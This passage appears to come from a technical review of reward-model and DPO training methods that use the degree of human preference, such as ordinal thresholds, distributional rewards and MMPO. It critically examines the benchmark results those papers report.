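Learning the thresholds doesn't eliminate hand-set numbers either. If every training pair already has a reward gap in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps the gaps in the right intervals and lowers the loss, so the rewards and thresholds can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty's weight is set by hand and affects the learned thresholds. Its best value, usually between 0.1 and 5, differed between models and datasets.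 They also excluded checkpoints from periods when the thresholds were changing quickly, a step that the other methods don't need.

The main tables compare ways of using the degree of preference, but they leave out the plain loss, so they don't show whether using the degree helps. A separate analysis with Llama and HelpSteer2 includes that baseline. The model trained with the plain loss ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, while the symmetric ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, or 35% fewer.

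Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize that the average size of a wrong gap also fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the rewards small. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without correcting any rankings. A fairer comparison would divide each model's wrong gaps by its typical gap.

### Can the model predict the degree?

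An ordinal model also predicts which level a rater will choose. On HelpSteer3, Afsharrad and colleagues' Llama model predicted the exact level for about 55% of validation pairs and came within one level for about 85%. The figures were much lower on HelpSteer2.

They also tested whether a developer could get the same result by training with another loss and then fitting thresholds to the finished model's gaps. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the distribution of preferences that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

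| Method, HelpSteer2 test pairs | Average error in levels | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted afterward | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterward | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterward | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric ordinal, thresholds learned in training | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Predicting a tie every time | About 1.4 | About 22% | About 55% |

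The ordinal model learned something about degrees, since it clearly beats the constant guess. But the three fitted models do worse than a rule that ignores the answers, which suggests a problem with the fitting. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the training pairs. A reward model tends to give larger and more accurate gaps to pairs it has already seen, so thresholds fitted to those pairs don't suit new ones. With margins, the share within one level fell from 77.8% on the training pairs to 48.7% on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to pairs held out from training would test more fairly whether they need to be learned jointly.

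### How much label noise matters

Afsharrad and colleagues tested two kinds of error in the labels. In the first, a label moves one level up or down at random. This made little difference even when every label moved, as the scores above show. They conclude that learned thresholds absorb raters' systematic biases, but these shifts were random. They also never reversed a preference, because a label of 1 becomes 0 or 2. Using labels from a rater who always overstates preferences by one level would test the claim more directly.

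In the second test, a random level replaces the original label. Since three of the seven levels favor the other answer, randomizing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of preferences.

| Share of labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The paper states that performance with 25% noise matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where the score falls by 0.039. Only the symmetric ordinal model was tested this way, so the results can't show that it tolerates noise better than a plain Bradley–Terry model.

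### Rewards as distributions

The methods so far give each answer one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a language model to give each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed list. As in the earlier method for comparing two judge distributions, the model's prediction depends on how often the chosen answer's rating would be the higher one:

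$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_r(s')$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For answers A and B in the earlier example of token-probability scores, B's rating is higher than A's with a probability of 0.45, so the loss is 0.80 if a rater chose B. The probability of a tie adds to the loss, so training moves the chosen answer's probability toward higher ratings and the rejected answer's toward lower ones.

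The developers also label some answers "good", "normal" or "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality, and they train the model to concentrate its probability in the matching part of the scale. Each label describes a single answer, so the method combines comparisons with a very coarse rating.

The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averages 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks before the quality labels are added, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. These models also differ in their starting point and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using distributions. Adding the quality labels changed little. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points on the average that excludes RewardBench, which the paper leaves out because of contamination, but fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench for all four model sizes.

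The paper also argues that distributions can capture disagreement among annotators, for example with one peak at a low rating and another at a high one. But the comparisons may not show which answer the annotators disagree about. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, a model could give A a 5 every time and give B a 1 with 70% probability and a 9 with 30%. It could also give B a 5 every time and give A a 9 with 70% probability and a 1 with 30%. Both fit the choices perfectly, but the first suggests that raters disagree about B and the second that they disagree about A. Comparisons with other answers, or several quality labels per answer, could help distinguish the two cases.

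Other developers remove disagreement before training. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put back the pairs they had filtered out for disagreement, their best scaled model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. It fell to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar. This supports the filtering if the goal is a higher RewardBench score. However, RewardBench counts one answer in each pair as correct, so a model can't score higher by representing a real division of opinion.

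### From reward models to trained language models

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. The experiments by Meta and by Afsharrad and colleagues test only the reward model. Two other studies train the language model itself, mostly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the same formula for the ideal model as OpenChat, with a reference model π_ref in place of the distribution of the training data. Solving it for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. The constant *Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap:

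$$\Delta = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

Putting this gap into the plain loss gives DPO, and putting it into any of the other four comparison losses gives a version of DPO that uses the degree of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues derive an ordinal DPO this way but leave testing it to future work.

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested soft labels in DPO. Their method, MMPO, sets each label to σ(γ*m*), where *m* is the difference between the two answers' scores and γ is a constant they tune on validation data. The target gap is therefore γ*m*. In their illustration, a 9-point difference gives a label of 0.95 and a 3-point difference gives about 0.7.

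The scores came from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback or from votes on Reddit answers in the SHP dataset. The trained models then answered MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4 graded their answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and data | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 5.13 | 5.57 |
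| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO scored higher in every comparison, but its gains on UltraFeedback are small. When Kim, Seo and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with no difference in score and trained Gemma 7B with ordinary DPO, its grade fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Those pairs contain no real preference, so it is hard to see why removing them would do so much harm. If the drop is mostly chance, a gain of 0.13 could be chance too.

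The SHP results are more convincing. Ordinary DPO lowered Gemma 7B's grade from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. Much of the benefit comes from giving less weight to pairs with small differences in votes. A simpler method, dropping the 43% of pairs with the smallest differences, brought DPO's grade up to 7.08.

MMPO may also help because it limits the size of the gaps. In the third pass through the UltraFeedback data, the DPO-trained Gemma 7B model's gaps rose sharply and its grade fell, while the MMPO model's gaps stayed moderate. A constant soft label of 0.9 or 0.8 for every pair would also limit the gaps, but training with one scored only 7.12. This suggests that the differences between the labels matter, although run-to-run variation makes the comparison uncertain. On human preference data, MMPO cut the expected calibration error from 0.198 to 0.097.

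Kim, Seo and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the same soft labels, which raised RewardBench scores from 63.6% to 65.7% for the 2B size and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the 7B size. Each reward model then picked the best of several answers from an untuned starting model. With 16 answers, the plain reward models did as well as the MMPO models or slightly better. With 256, the MMPO models scored higher, with 5.28 against 5.16 for the 2B size and 7.45 against 7.40 for the 7B size. A reward model's errors have more chances to affect the choice when there are more answers, so this pattern is consistent with the MMPO models making fewer large errors, but the differences are small.

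Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared plain, margin and scaled DPO on HelpSteer2-Preference. In the table, the AlpacaEval and Arena Hard scores are win rates (%) judged by GPT-4 models. The last two rows use reinforcement learning with their best reward model. To build it, they started from the regression model, trained it with the scaled loss, and then extrapolated the change in the weights.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
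|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| DPO, plain, on comparisons derived from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The three versions perform too similarly to support the researchers' view that scaled DPO is the best, which they take as a sign that using the degree of preference matters. Their scores differ by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, where each has a standard error of about 1.7, and by 0.3 on Arena Hard, where the confidence intervals extend almost 3 points either way. The source of the comparisons made a bigger difference. The AlpacaEval win rate fell by 7.8 points when the researchers derived the comparisons from HelpSteer2's ratings instead of asking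 annotators to compare the answers.

The strong results from reinforcement learning can't be credited to the scaled loss either, because the researchers didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with a reward model trained without the degree of preference. Changing the training algorithm from PPO to REINFORCE while keeping the same reward model raised the Arena Hard win rate by 26.4 points.
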